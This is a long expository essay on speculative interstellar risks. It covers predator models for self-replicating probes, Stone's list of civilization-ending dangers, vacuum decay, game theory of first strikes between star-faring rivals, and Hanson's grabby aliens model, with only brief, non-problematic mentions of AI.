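Forgan simulated ordinary and predator probes travelling between 500 linked stars, all about 23,000 to 33,000 light-years from the galaxy's centre. In his basic run, each star could support 20,000 ordinary probes. The two populations rose and fell together about every nine million years, in shrinking swings, until both were steady. When he made travel between stars a million times rarer, the network took 200 to 400 million years to settle but ended with almost the same totals. Giving stars different growth rates or resources kept the populations swinging. Ordinary probes survived in large numbers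 in every case, so he concluded that predators cannot explain why nobody has seen a probe.

With Forgan's basic settings, the equations balance at about 1,000 ordinary probes and 430 predators per star. The predators keep the number of ordinary probes 95 per cent below what the star could support, but this fails as a defence because the remaining thousand can start again wherever predators are scarce. Forgan's growth and death rates are placeholders, since nobody has a real probe to measure, and he assumes that raw material never runs out.

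The result depends even more on whether predators need prey to survive. Foxes starve without rabbits, but a mutant probe could probably still mine asteroids. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, added a term that lets predators grow on raw material as well. In their model, the ordinary probes then die out, and the predators replace them and multiply about as fast as the original probes would have done.

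Chen and colleagues also warn against the obvious safeguard of programming a probe to stop copying itself once it has changed too much to recognize its relatives. This ties recognition to feeding, so a single fault might disturb both and produce a mutant that lives only on other probes. The number of probes would then stop growing exponentially. Chen and colleagues count that as a failure because they want the probes to spread, but somebody trying to contain an outbreak would want it. Hunters that could eat only other probes would limit the outbreak without ending it. Hunters that could also live on raw material might end it, but their makers would then have to control a second replicator.

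Predators built to hunt the replicators would also start too late to contain them. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) points out that predators have to stop and copy themselves just as their prey do, so their territory always stays smaller than their prey's. Predators that stopped less often might catch up in one direction, but never in all directions at once. Defenders would therefore have to meet the replicators at each star.

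### Stone's list of dangers to a whole galaxy

A common argument for settling space is that no single disaster could then kill everyone. Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, an essay that he posted on the Effective Altruism Forum as a doctoral student, agrees for most disasters. Settlers on other planets would survive an asteroid impact or a nuclear war on Earth, and settlers around distant stars would survive a supernova. Stone worries about what remains, the disasters that could ruin a civilization however far it had spread. He gives his best guess of the probability that each is possible, and of the probability that it would end a galactic civilization if it happened:

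| Danger | Possible | Would end a galactic civilization |
|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% |
| Strange matter, a hypothetical form that converts ordinary matter on contact | 20% | 80% |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% |
| Decay of subatomic particles | 10% | 100% |
| Time travel | 10% | 50% |
| Changes to the basic constants of physics | 10% | 100% |
| Interaction with other universes | 10% | 100% |
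| Collapse of society or loss of what makes it valuable | 10% | 100% |
| Artificial superintelligence | 100% | 80% |
| Conflict with aliens | 75% | 90% |

Stone suspects that the list includes fewer than half of the real dangers, just as a Roman would have missed most modern ones. He thinks the most likely motive for deliberate destruction is a wish to end suffering on an astronomical scale.

### How small risks add up

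Stone argues that the motive hardly matters, because even a tiny chance becomes a near certainty given enough actors and time. If each settlement has a probability p per century of starting a catastrophe that nobody can stop, and there are N settlements for T centuries, the probability of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − p)^(NT).

If the risk of a catastrophe is one in a million per settlement per century, 1,000 settlements over a million years (ten million settlement-centuries) would have an expected ten catastrophes. The chance of avoiding them all is e⁻¹⁰, about one in 22,000.

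In a comment on the essay, Ord gives a simple model showing why spreading out helps at first. Each planet has a 10 per cent chance per century of ruining itself and a one-in-a-million chance of ruining everybody. One planet alone faces a risk of 10 per cent per century, and two face about 1 per cent, because either can resettle the other. The total risk is lowest with about six planets. Beyond that, each new planet adds more risk than it removes, and with a million planets the risk reaches 63 per cent per century. Ord says he chose the numbers arbitrarily, but with any numbers of this kind the risk must eventually rise as planets are added.

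The sum changes a great deal if the risk falls with time, or if the same unknown fact decides the fate of every settlement. The table applies each change to the 1,000 settlements over a million years:

| Assumption | Expected number of catastrophes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Constant risk, independent settlements | 10 | 99.995% |
| Risk falls by 0.1% each century | 1 | 63% |
| Risk falls by 1% each century | 0.1 | 9.5% |
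| Constant risk, but a 90% chance that physics allows no such catastrophe | 1 | 10% |

A falling risk from each settlement protects a civilization only if it falls faster than the number of settlements grows. If settlements double every thousand years, the risk from each one must halve in that time to keep the total steady. To keep the total risk from 100 billion star systems below 1 per cent per century, the risk from each must stay below one in ten trillion per century. Ord doubts that this is achievable. He suggests settling most systems in ways that cannot endanger others, for example with robots that only harvest energy, or with people who live in virtual worlds and cannot affect anything outside.

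The last row of the table shows the effect of shared uncertainty. Another commenter, Michael St Jules, compares the situation to tossing a coin that may have heads on both sides, where heads means no catastrophe. Each heads makes a two-headed coin more likely, so the tosses are not independent for somebody who does not know which coin it is. Suppose the probability that a galaxy-wide catastrophe is possible starts at 50 per cent. If the 1,000 settlements have survived for 100,000 years, it should fall to about 27 per cent.

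Settlements can also be alike by design. In reply to Stone, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris suggests that copies of one well-tested AI system might watch every settlement for forbidden research. If the system worked, it would work nearly everywhere, and the number of settlements would matter much less, but every settlement would share any flaw in it.

Stone's arithmetic is correct, but it shows only that an unstoppable catastrophe will probably happen eventually if one is possible and the risk does not fall quickly enough. Most of the disagreement is about whether anything on his list is both possible and unstoppable.

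### Whether defenders could stop replicators

Stone believes that in the long run offence always beats defence, though he says few of the people he has talked to agree. He cannot imagine a defence against a replicator that studies its opponents and redesigns itself to beat them. As a historical analogy, he says that countries take thousands of years to build but nuclear weapons could destroy any of them within an hour.

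The researcher Lukas Finnveden replies that an advanced civilization could probably watch for weapons built by replicators and destroy them before they became dangerous. He notes that Stross's scenario involves killing civilizations while they are still primitive. He also leans towards defence dominance in general because of jitter, though without much confidence.

Physics supports Finnveden when a replicator attacks a system that already has industry. The replicator would arrive with almost nothing and have to multiply unnoticed. It would be hardest to find far from the star, but at 1,000 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, sunlight is a million times weaker than on Earth, so it would have to grow slowly, find another energy source, or move inwards towards the defenders. Defenders who could see an outbreak spreading from 1,000 light-years away would have 9,000 years' notice if the front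 advanced at a tenth of light speed, and about ten years' notice at 99 per cent.

This reply is weaker if many stars are empty, because replicators that met no resistance could build swarms around thousands of them and then attack a settled system with far more power than it had. With 1,000 stars, sweeping a system with lasers out to 100 AU would take them less than two years instead of 1,750. Replicators are therefore most dangerous to newcomers such as humanity and to settlers who still hold only a small share of the stars around them. In a galaxy where people occupy or watch almost every star, Stone's 75 per cent looks much too high.

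### Vacuum decay

There would be no defence against vacuum decay. The vacuum is the lowest-energy state of the fields that fill space, and Scientific American's *The Quantum Bubble That Could Destroy the Universe* compares it to a boulder resting in a valley. If there is a deeper valley beyond the next hill, the vacuum is only metastable, meaning it is stable for now but could drop to the lower state. A large enough bubble of that lower state would grow at almost the speed of light, so nobody would see it coming in time to act. The laws of physics inside it would be different, and chemistry would be impossible there.

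Stone's 50 per cent for vacuum decay came from a survey he ran with three colleagues, reported in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (Stone, Saleh and colleagues, 2025). They asked 105 experts how likely it was that the vacuum is only metastable, and 20 answered. The average was 45.6 per cent, but the answers fell into three groups. Seven people gave between 70 and 95 per cent because the Standard Model, the current theory of particles, predicts metastability. Seven gave 10 per cent or less, mostly because they expect the theory to fail at the high energies involved. The other six gave 50 per cent, many of them to indicate that nobody can know.

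Finnveden points out that this question was about whether vacuum decay is possible in principle. The survey had a separate question about whether arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger it, assuming that the vacuum is metastable. Eleven of the 20 respondents answered zero. Some reasoned that the hot early universe, or 13.7 billion years of natural collisions, would already have triggered decay if it could be triggered. Five answered 90 per cent or more, on the grounds that a determined civilization can eventually do whatever physics allows. Stone and colleagues report an average of 18.8 per cent, which cannot be right, because those five answers and two others of 10 and 50 per cent bring the average of all 20 to at least 25 per cent.

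Stone replied to Finnveden by defending his figure as a personal estimate and siding with the five optimists about technology. Finnveden answered that physics also allows a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms, but nobody could build one because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms of matter. This counterexample refutes the general principle that anything physics allows can be built, but it does not show that triggering vacuum decay is impossible.

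The most detailed attempt to settle the question, a later post called *Destroying the universe*, puts the chance that the vacuum is metastable at about 90 per cent and the chance that an advanced civilization could trigger its decay at about 25 per cent. In the best-understood case, which involves the Higgs field that gives particles their mass, the energy needed is less than a kilojoule (about a quarter of a food calorie). But a great many Higgs particles would have to converge on one tiny region as a single coordinated wave, and no known method comes close to producing one. Colliding particles harder does not help, because the collision makes a fireball instead. Physicists disagree about whether microscopic black holes could trigger the decay, and making them might take an accelerator on the scale of a galaxy.

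*Vacuum Decay*, an earlier write-up of the survey, adds that somebody might pursue the technology as a defence or as a threat to gain supremacy. Anyone who carried out the threat would die with everyone else, so it could only work on rivals who believed those making it were willing to die.

### Outrunning the catastrophe

Settlers already moving away might escape. In the discussion under Stone's essay, Jelle Donders suggested that no disaster could reach every probe if they flew in opposite directions at nearly the speed of light, because they would separate at nearly twice that speed. Dan Keys corrected him, pointing out that speeds do not simply add in relativity. Two probes that leave home in opposite directions at 70 per cent of light speed recede from each other at 94 per cent, so a signal from one can still catch the other. Donders then accepted that only a thin shell of settlers at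 the outer edge would survive a bubble that started near the centre.

Settlers can escape replicators by setting out earlier and travelling just as fast. Vacuum decay is much harder to outrun. *Destroying the universe* models it by assuming that settlers expand at light speed and that some galaxies trigger decay as soon as people reach them. Cosmic expansion limits how far each bubble can spread. If the expected number of triggers within reach, N, is large, about 12/N of the galaxies survive, nearly all of them near the edge of the reachable region. If N is 1,000, about 1.2 per cent survive.

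Slower settlers survive only if each galaxy takes some time to trigger decay, because a bubble that starts later has less time to spread before cosmic expansion puts the remaining galaxies out of its reach. With a delay of a million years, settlers would have to expand at about 99.994 per cent of light speed to outrun the bubbles. This is almost exactly the speed at which Sandberg's thin rod melts in interstellar gas, and it leaves no time for stops. With a delay of 100 million years, 99.4 per cent would be enough. If settlers go slower than required, the bubbles catch the frontier too, and almost nothing survives.

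### How much weight the percentages can bear

Stone calls his figures guesses. He gave the speculative physics a probability of about 10 per cent to express uncertainty, and says a conservative figure would be closer to 1 per cent. In the essay he calls an eventual catastrophe effectively certain if one is possible, while in the comments he explains that the "probably" in the title means just over 50 per cent.

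The total is very sensitive to such choices. If the ten dangers in his table are independent, his figures imply a 99.6 per cent chance that at least one is both possible and able to end a galactic civilization. Finnveden argues that defenders would usually beat replicators, hostile superintelligence and aliens, and that the collapse of society does not spread from one place to everywhere else. Suppose he is right and those four dangers are left out. Suppose also that each danger from speculative physics has a 1 per cent chance and vacuum decay has a 10 per cent chance, which is roughly what the survey's answers imply for vacuum decay. The total then falls to about 14 per cent, and no observation so far rules out either figure.

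The low estimate of 14 per cent undermines the claim in Stone's title, but it does not make his worry unreasonable, because even that would be a serious risk to a whole galaxy. Some of the inputs could improve before anyone leaves the solar system. Better measurements of the top quark, the heaviest known particle, could show in the 2030s whether the Standard Model predicts a metastable vacuum. Engineers could also try to build a small factory that copies itself from raw rock, which would test Stone's 100 per cent estimate far better than another survey.

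## Game theory of striking first across light-years

A rival's settlements around a neighbouring star look much easier to destroy than to capture. Whether either side would attack depends largely on what it expects the other to do. Two groups that both prefer peace may still fight if each fears the other will attack first. Writers call this a Hobbesian trap, after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, and they disagree about whether great distances would make it deadlier.

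### Branwen's case for a first strike

*Colder Wars* (Gwern Branwen, 2009) argues that a first strike would be more tempting in space than it was in the early Cold War, when some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had many nuclear weapons. Branwen names four things that made a first strike tempting then: an attacker could hit every target at once, each blow was devastating, no defence could stop it, and the victim would see it too late to respond. In his view, all four hold more strongly in space. A country that loses a province in a conventional war can fall back and regroup, but people who all live on one planet have nowhere to fall back to. An attack can come from any direction, an asteroid can do more damage than any bomb, and a moon launched at nearly the speed of light would arrive shortly after the light from its launch.

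Deterrence requires some of the victim's weapons to survive the first strike. Branwen suggests that a fleet could drift silently in deep space, listening to broadcasts from home, and set off to retaliate if they stopped. The victim also has to know who attacked. On Earth, satellites track missiles, and the isotopes in fallout would identify the country that made a smuggled bomb. If a comet from the victim's own outer system hit its planet, the survivors could not tell who pushed it. One faction could steal a comet from a second faction's system and throw it at a third, which would then retaliate against the second.

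Much of Branwen's case combines the advantages of two different weapons. A comet pushed inwards from 50 times the Earth's distance from the Sun would be hard to trace, but it would take about 60 years to fall, giving a spacefaring victim time to find and deflect it. A moon at nearly light speed would leave no time for that, but accelerating Neptune's moon Triton to even half of light speed would take the Sun's whole output for about 25,000 years. Branwen concedes that people in the target system could see an effort on that scale. He also says it is unclear whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage, then assumes the worst. Small relativistic projectiles come closest to meeting his conditions, although their path points back towards the star that launched them unless the attacker sends them by a roundabout route.

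### The dark forest, premise by premise

Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008) made a similar argument famous. One of its characters compares the universe to a forest at night, in which every hunter hides and shoots any other hunter he finds. The character reasons from a few premises, some more plausible than others.

The safest premise is that every civilization wants to survive. Lane defends it in *Self-Preservation and Information* by arguing that any intelligent agent needs to preserve itself and acquire resources, whatever its ultimate goals. But wanting to survive is as good a reason to hide or make peace as to attack.

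The character also assumes that civilizations keep growing while the amount of matter stays fixed. The blog post *Broadcasting in the Dark Forest* (2016) likens his starting points to utility maximization and scarcity, two foundations of economics. But scarcity may take a long time to matter. In *MAD with Aliens?*, Janne Korhonen notes that people who can travel between stars must already know how to recycle almost everything aboard a ship, and would find asteroids and giant planets more convenient than an inhabited world. This argument works well for slow settlers but poorly for Hanson's racing settlers, because their demand at the frontier quickly catches up with supply.

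Neither side can tell whether the other is friendly, or whether the other believes them to be friendly. *Dark Forest Theory vs. Cooperation Theory*, a fan-site page by the Wallfacer Project, states the premise that suspicion grows faster than trust over interstellar distances. *A Game of Stars* (Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis, 2018) offers a philosophical reason for this suspicion. Words get their meaning from how people use them, so learning an unknown language takes interaction in a shared setting, which an exchange of radio signals cannot provide. This reasoning applies to aliens but hardly to factions from Earth, who already share languages. It also depends on the speed of light, because easy and fast communication might let strangers learn to cooperate.

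Technology can leap ahead without warning, so a weak neighbour may have become a deadly one by the time an attacker's fleet arrives. Reiss and Feng give the extreme example of travellers approaching Earth so fast that their clocks run 10,000 times slower. The travellers would watch humanity's roughly 10,000-year progress from hunting and gathering to launching interstellar probes in less than a year. Reiss and Feng think this would give them a strong motive to hide or to destroy possible rivals early.

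The novel's character concludes that a civilization should stay silent and destroy any other that it finds. *Dark Forest Theory* (Changkun Ou, 2026) shows that this conclusion does not follow from the two axioms about survival and finite matter without further conditions. *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, objects that a good reason to fear an aggressor is not a good reason to become one. The advice to stay silent is also doubtful. In the model of *Game of active search for extraterrestrial intelligence*, some aliens want conversation and others want to exploit whoever answers, and the best policy is to send signals occasionally, and less often as the risk grows.

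### How well a strike has to work

The argument also needs the shot to succeed and the shooter to escape punishment. An invented model shows how much depends on this. Two rivals each care only about surviving. A strike disarms its target with probability s, and if it fails, the target retaliates and destroys the striker. A side that strikes first therefore survives with probability s. A side that waits faces a probability p that its rival will strike, and that strike also succeeds with probability s, so the waiting side survives with probability 1 − ps. Striking first is better if

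s > 1 − ps, or p > (1 − s)/s.

If strikes work nine times in ten, striking first is the better choice once the chance of being attacked exceeds about 11 per cent. If they work 99 times in 100, the threshold falls to about 1 per cent. If they work half the time or less, striking first is no better than waiting, even against a rival who is certain to attack.

In this model, forces that can survive an attack protect both sides better than good intentions do. Suppose each side thinks the other has a 30 per cent chance of attacking, and that a strike succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Both have a reason to strike, and they still would if diplomacy halved those estimates to 15 per cent. If both instead hid enough weapons to cut the success rate to 70 per cent, neither would have a reason to strike unless it thought the other's chance of attacking was above 43 per cent.

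The risk of attack also builds up over time. Korhonen recalls that in 1954 an American military study group presented President Eisenhower with a plan to provoke a war before the Soviet Union had enough thermonuclear weapons to threaten the United States. Its supporters reasoned that a war with any chance of happening would happen eventually, and that a later war would be worse. By the same logic, a rival with a one-in-10,000 chance of attacking in any year passes the 11 per cent threshold after about 1,200 years. Civilizations that expect to last for millions of years would find almost any neighbour too dangerous to leave alone, unless a first strike were likely to fail.

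Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis base their warning about first contact on a two-player game from the Cold War. Attacking is "risk-dominant" in this game, meaning it is the better choice for a player who thinks the rival is as likely to attack as not. In the invented model, this is true only if strikes work more than two thirds of the time. Their conclusion that fear alone could lead to mutual destruction therefore depends on how well interstellar weapons work, which cannot be determined from a theory of language.

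The same assumption matters in *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap* (Kuusela and Roy, 2024), which reports a simulation of civilizations whose technology grows along an S-shaped curve. At each step, one civilization could hide, attack or do nothing. An attack on a weaker civilization within range always succeeded, and being destroyed was the worst possible outcome. The only penalty for attacking was moral, and it was zero for selfish civilizations. Selfish civilizations always produced a warlike universe. Civilizations that disliked killing also sometimes attacked when they could not tell what a growing neighbour intended. A success rate of 100 per cent lowers the threshold in the invented model to zero, so any fear at all justifies an attack unless conscience prevents it. Kuusela and Roy also assume that news and weapons arrive instantly, so their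 simulation leaves out most of the effects of distance.

### Korhonen's case for holding fire

Korhonen thinks that a would-be attacker could almost never be confident enough. It would have to identify all the important targets, hit them, permanently destroy the victim's ability to retaliate, and have no other neighbour willing and able to attack it. He combines the four probabilities:

P(punished) = 1 − P(identified) × P(hit) × P(destroyed) × P(no other avenger).

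An attacker who was 95 per cent sure of meeting each of four independent conditions for escaping punishment would still face an 18.5 per cent chance of it, and one who was 90 per cent sure would face 34 per cent. One analyst compares this risk with a study of nuclear deterrence, which assumes that threatening ten cities is enough to deter the United States or Russia. The ten largest American cities hold about 8 per cent of the country's population, so he suggests that an expected loss of 1 to 10 per cent of everything it has might deter an advanced civilization.

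The formula probably overstates the danger to the attacker. Good intelligence would help with all four conditions, and if they always held or failed together, the chance of punishment would be only 5 per cent. Korhonen also leaves out the danger of waiting. If his two results are taken as the chance that a strike fails in the invented model, striking is better than waiting once the chance of being attacked exceeds 23 or 52 per cent, depending on the result used. By his numbers, an attacker would therefore spare a neighbour that seemed fairly harmless, but might still strike one it feared greatly.

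Korhonen also argues that the strongest civilizations have the least reason to attack. Destroying a civilization that can never threaten the attacker does not make the attacker safer, and if the victim can threaten it, the attacker has to worry about survivors. He thinks a very old and hostile civilization would have put automated sentinels in every star system long ago, rather than waiting for its victims to develop radio.

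Even a few survivors could be dangerous. Korhonen says that 5,000 people growing by 1 per cent a year could reach seven billion in a little over 700 years, but at that rate it would take about 1,400 years. Reaching seven billion in 700 years would require growth of 2 per cent. Either way, an attacker who wanted lasting safety would gain little time unless it stayed to hunt down the survivors.

### Old news and slow answers

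Distance makes an attacker's information old. Korhonen calculates that a million civilizations spread evenly through the Milky Way would be about 200 light-years apart, so an attack would land at least 400 years after the light that guided it had left the target. With only 100,000 civilizations, the delay would be almost 900 years. The attacker might also misinterpret what it saw. A sixteenth-century captain who saw sailing boats off a modern beach resort, for example, might conclude that his war galleon could take the town. A powerful civilization might also set up a weak-looking decoy to find out which of its neighbours were aggressive.

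Rivals from Earth would probably settle much closer together. But even at 10 light-years, an attacker's latest view of its target would be 21 years old when a projectile travelling at 90 per cent of light speed arrived. If the target's industry doubled every three years, it would have grown 128-fold in that time, and some of the target's new weapons might be out of the projectile's reach.

A strike also arrives too late to prevent any attack that the rival launches while it is on its way, so two strikes can cross in space and destroy both sides. If a fraction f of the danger falls before the strike can land, the condition in the invented model becomes

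p > (1 − s)/[s(1 − fs)].

If a first strike works nine times in ten, it is worth launching only when the risk of being attacked is above 11 per cent. That threshold rises to 20 per cent if half of the danger comes before the strike lands, and to 58 per cent if nine tenths of it does. A longer flight therefore weakens the case for pre-emption, because more of the danger comes before the strike can remove it.

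Diplomacy suffers from the same delay, and a side that launched by mistake would have little time to call off the strike. Over 10 light-years, an order to turn aside would reach the projectile before impact only if the attacker sent it within about 1.1 years of launch. But Korhonen points out that slow weapons remove a major danger of nuclear deterrence, the need to keep forces on constant alert. A victim loses little by taking a few years to confirm that an attack is real before it retaliates.

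### Unknown attackers and unseen witnesses

A striker that nobody can identify has much less to fear. Let r be the chance that a victim who survives finds the right attacker and hits back. A failed strike then leads to the striker's destruction with probability r, and striking pays if p exceeds r(1 − s)/s. The table gives the chance of being attacked above which striking first pays, for the basic model and for the two changes:

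| Chance that a strike works | Basic model | Half the danger comes before the strike lands | Survivors hit back one time in four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 2% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 11% | 20% | 3% |
| 70% | 43% | 66% | 11% |
| 50% | Never | Never | 25% |

Although delay makes striking first less attractive, anonymity makes it more attractive. Anonymity also weakens the protection that hidden forces give, because strikes that usually fail may still be worth trying if the survivors probably won't know whom to blame. Branwen's point about attribution is therefore stronger than his argument about throwing moons, but it applies best where there are many suspects. Factions from Earth might have only a few hostile neighbours, and the victim would know all their stars.

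Other civilizations may also be watching. Korhonen expects most witnesses to be relatives of the attacker or the victim, such as their colonies, because independent civilizations are probably rare. Relatives are likely to be in contact and compete for the same kinds of places to live, so they have good reason to worry about a neighbour that exterminates others. A footnote in *Why Hobbes' State of Nature Is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game* makes the same objection to attacking first among people without a government, because the attacker marks herself as someone the others should eliminate first. Jebari and Asker (2024), in *Saved by the Dark Forest*, argue that finding one alien civilization nearby would suggest many more undetected ones. Since those civilizations have not attacked us, something may be restraining them, and if both sides believed that, neither would need to strike.

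Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, models unseen parties mathematically. Of the 16 earlier works he examined on when to strike first, ten assume a known set of players. In one example, an aggressor is certain to attack, and each attack has a 99 per cent chance of success. The defender can strike first with a 90 per cent chance of success, and has a 10 per cent chance per period of dying from other causes. Over three periods, the defender can expect to be alive at the start of 2.63 of them if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing. But Dam proves that striking remains the better choice regardless of the defender's other beliefs only if the defender thinks there is at most a 44.5 per cent chance that an unseen party will act. This limit falls to 39.8 per cent over seven periods and 3.9 per cent over about two hundred.

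An unseen party might punish a strike and reward restraint, or do the reverse. If there is an even chance that such a party will act, no argument based only on the known rival holds, whether it favours striking or restraint. Dam's result does not show that striking is usually a mistake, because he allows unseen parties to do almost anything, including keeping the defender alive almost indefinitely. The result also matters less to factions from Earth that have tracked every launch.

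Having many witnesses may also make an attack more likely. Dam describes a game in Navarro and Pereau (2026), in *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy*, in which many hidden civilizations each want a newly discovered planet destroyed but would rather somebody else did it. If an anonymous attack takes resources c and its success is worth v to each of them, the chance that at least one attacks approaches 1 − c/v as their number grows. If the attack takes a tenth of what its success is worth, the chance approaches 90 per cent. The result assumes that every civilization wants the planet destroyed and that none can be blamed, roughly as the novel does.

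### Hitting a settlement while it is young

A first strike is most likely to work when the rival has just arrived, because an established neighbour could hit the new Dyson swarm before it could power much of a defence. Later, the settlers would have sensors, habitats far from their star and perhaps colonies of their own. If strikes worked 95 per cent of the time in the early years and 50 per cent of the time afterwards, a neighbour who thought the settlers had a 20 per cent chance of ever attacking would have a reason to strike early but not later.

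Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Dam summarizes work by Robert Powell and Colin Krainin, who found that a declining state fights a rising one when power shifts too fast for bargaining to compensate. Suppose that two sides are dividing a region, and that fighting would destroy a tenth of its value for each side. The stronger side has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war today, so it can expect 60 per cent of the region's value by fighting. In a generation its chance of winning will have fallen to 40 per cent. The rising side could then expect 50 per cent by fighting and would accept no less, leaving the declining side at most 50 per cent, which is less than it can expect by fighting now. The rising side would promise it more now, but nothing would hold the rising side to that promise later.

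The shift in power has to exceed what peace would save, which is a fifth of the region in this example. War between stars would probably destroy most of the prize, which raises that threshold, but young settlements may also grow much faster than any state has. A new colony is safer if its founders hold other systems, because a strike on the colony would leave their weapons elsewhere intact. A faction with only one settlement lacks this protection, so its best defence would be to scatter hidden outposts and weapons before starting any large construction that its neighbours could see.

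### Promises made before parting

Korhonen assumes that civilizations cannot verify one another's peaceful intentions without a physical visit, but rivals from Earth could inspect one another's probes before launch. Korhonen and Branwen write about human and alien governments and do not consider whether AI decision-makers could bind themselves to promises. Assadi suggests that AI systems might preserve their values indefinitely by correcting copying errors. If he is right, an AI system could keep a promise for longer than any government has lasted.

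It would be harder to prove to a rival 10 light-years away that the promise still held. If a colony rewrote its instructions, its neighbours might notice nothing until it launched an attack, and the projectiles would arrive soon after the light from the launch. Agreements can also fail without anyone cheating. Once colonies separate, each will learn things the others don't know, such as which new weapons work. If two colonies make different guesses about what the other has learned, each may think the other is breaking the agreement.

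Threats to retaliate need less trust. Kuusela and Roy assume that a rational civilization would not retaliate for its own sake. If rivals expect this of a victim, r is close to zero, and hidden weapons no longer deter anyone. A machine built to retaliate regardless of the benefit would restore the threat, and its builders would want everyone to inspect it before parting. Branwen's silent fleet would work this way. It could also mistake a broken transmitter for the end of its civilization, or attack the wrong star. Its makers could reduce these risks by having it check for many years before acting, because the delay matters little when retaliation takes decades to arrive.

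### Motives that remain when conquest does not pay

If Millidge is right that invaders would use more resources than they could gain, few civilizations would attack for territory. Some might still attack to prevent an attack on themselves, mainly those that have the means but feel vulnerable. Korhonen thinks the most dangerous neighbour may be one that can send probes to other stars but still lives in a single system, since one attack could destroy it and it therefore has reason to strike first. Any other civilization's ability to travel between stars would threaten it, because a one-tonne probe moving at half the speed of light carries the energy of 3.3 billion tonnes of TNT, about half the yield that Korhonen gives for all the nuclear weapons on Earth. He expects distant colonies to decide for themselves whether to go to war, so a peaceful home world would not guarantee peaceful colonies.

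Ideological attackers are harder to deter. Korhonen leaves ideology out of his analysis but admits that aliens might consider it a sacred duty to destroy "inferior" species, whatever the risk. In the invented model, a civilization that cares only about its own survival never attacks a harmless rival. One that also values the rival's destruction a fifth as much as its own survival would attack if strikes worked more than 83 per cent of the time, and one that valued the two equally would attack if they worked more than 50 per cent of the time. Weapons that can survive an attack still help against such an enemy, but the defender needs more of them.

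Dam also considers an agent that values only the damage it can do. Such an agent may still hold back, because being destroyed would stop it from doing more damage, at least until it expects no further chance to do any. This gives some support to Korhonen's view that even irrationally aggressive civilizations can probably be deterred.

Baum (2010) argues in *Universalist ethics in extraterrestrial encounter* that the outcome of a meeting between two civilizations may depend on their values as well as on how much damage each can do. A universalist civilization, one that values the lives of others as well as its own, would have less reason to attack. However, Kuusela and Roy's simulations suggest that uncertainty about a growing neighbour could still lead it to strike first.

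A war could start by accident. Korhonen imagines a human probe that flies past an apparently empty system and damages a civilization hiding there. Its people might mistake the damage for an attack and strike back to prevent another. He wants mission planners to make sure before launch that nobody lives at the destination, or that the probe could not look like a weapon to anyone who does.

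## What the empty sky does and does not show

Nobody has seen a war between stars, but astronomers can look for signs of settlement where one might happen. They have not confirmed settlers around any of the more than 10²⁰ star systems in view. This is puzzling because, if Hart and Tipler were right about how fast settlers could spread, a single expanding civilization could have settled every star system in the Milky Way long before humans evolved.

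The simplest explanation for the empty sky is that expansions through space begin too rarely for one to have reached Earth. Hanson accepted in 1998 that this would leave nothing to explain, but he asked whether the sky could look just as empty if such expansions were more common.

### A burned region that looks untouched

The lack of alien visitors and radio signals did not surprise Hanson much, because settlers might have missed a few systems and astronomers had searched so little for signals. The unused resources puzzled him more. A survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars had found that the matter around each one intercepted less than one per cent of its light.

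His racing settlers, who use the easiest resources and leave the rest, would explain the empty sky. Those who fell behind would be too hurried to build Dyson swarms or signal their neighbours, and the solar system would be one of the few places the settlers missed.

Hanson drew four predictions from this account. Astronomers should find a wall of new settlement, which could be very far away if the front passed long ago. Nearby systems should lack the materials that support the fastest growth, with a sharp cutoff that natural processes cannot explain. Abandoned mines and launchers should remain, since the settlers had no reason to hide them. Wrecked seeds and engine exhaust may be drifting between the stars.

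Nobody has found any of these, but only the wall would be easy to see from Earth. The solar system is a poor place to test for the others because the theory treats it as an exception. The empty sky does count against one version of the story, Hanson's 2008 account, in which stragglers who can defend their stars settle down and fill the region behind the front. If such a wave of settlement had passed here long ago, Earth's neighbourhood should now be settled.

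### The grabby aliens model

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, start from a different puzzle, that humanity seems to have arrived early. Many small stars will shine for hundreds or thousands of times as long as the Sun, so most chances for life to evolve lie in the future. They propose that expanding civilizations will soon fill the universe, leaving nowhere for later civilizations to evolve. They call a civilization "grabby" if it expands at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it holds, and gives up territory only to other grabby civilizations.

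One of the model's three parameters is n, the number of hard steps from dead matter to a grabby civilization. A hard step is one that would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing all n steps within a time T grows as Tⁿ, so late arrivals are much more likely than early ones. If Earth's habitable period of about 5.4 billion years contains e hard steps, the gaps between them should average 5.4/(e + 1) billion years. The gap of about 0.4 billion years before life appeared suggests 12 or 13 steps, while the roughly 1.1 billion years of habitability left suggest about four. Hanson and colleagues use six as their middle estimate, with a plausible range of three to 12.

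Another parameter is how often grabby civilizations arise. Hanson and colleagues estimate it by assuming that humanity's date, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, is a typical date for such a civilization to begin. They argue that this assumption holds even if humans never become grabby.

Hanson and colleagues use the empty sky to estimate how fast grabby civilizations expand. By the time a typical one begins, others should already hold a third to a half of the universe. If these expanded slowly, their territories would appear in the sky as discs far larger than the full Moon. If they expanded at nearly the speed of light, they would arrive soon after their light did, so few places would be left from which anyone could see them coming. Since we see no such discs, Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light.

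"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates that humanity's descendants would meet another expanding civilization in roughly 200 million to two billion years, and that each such civilization would eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. At the density of galaxies the paper uses, neighbouring civilizations would be roughly 370 million to 2.5 billion light-years apart.

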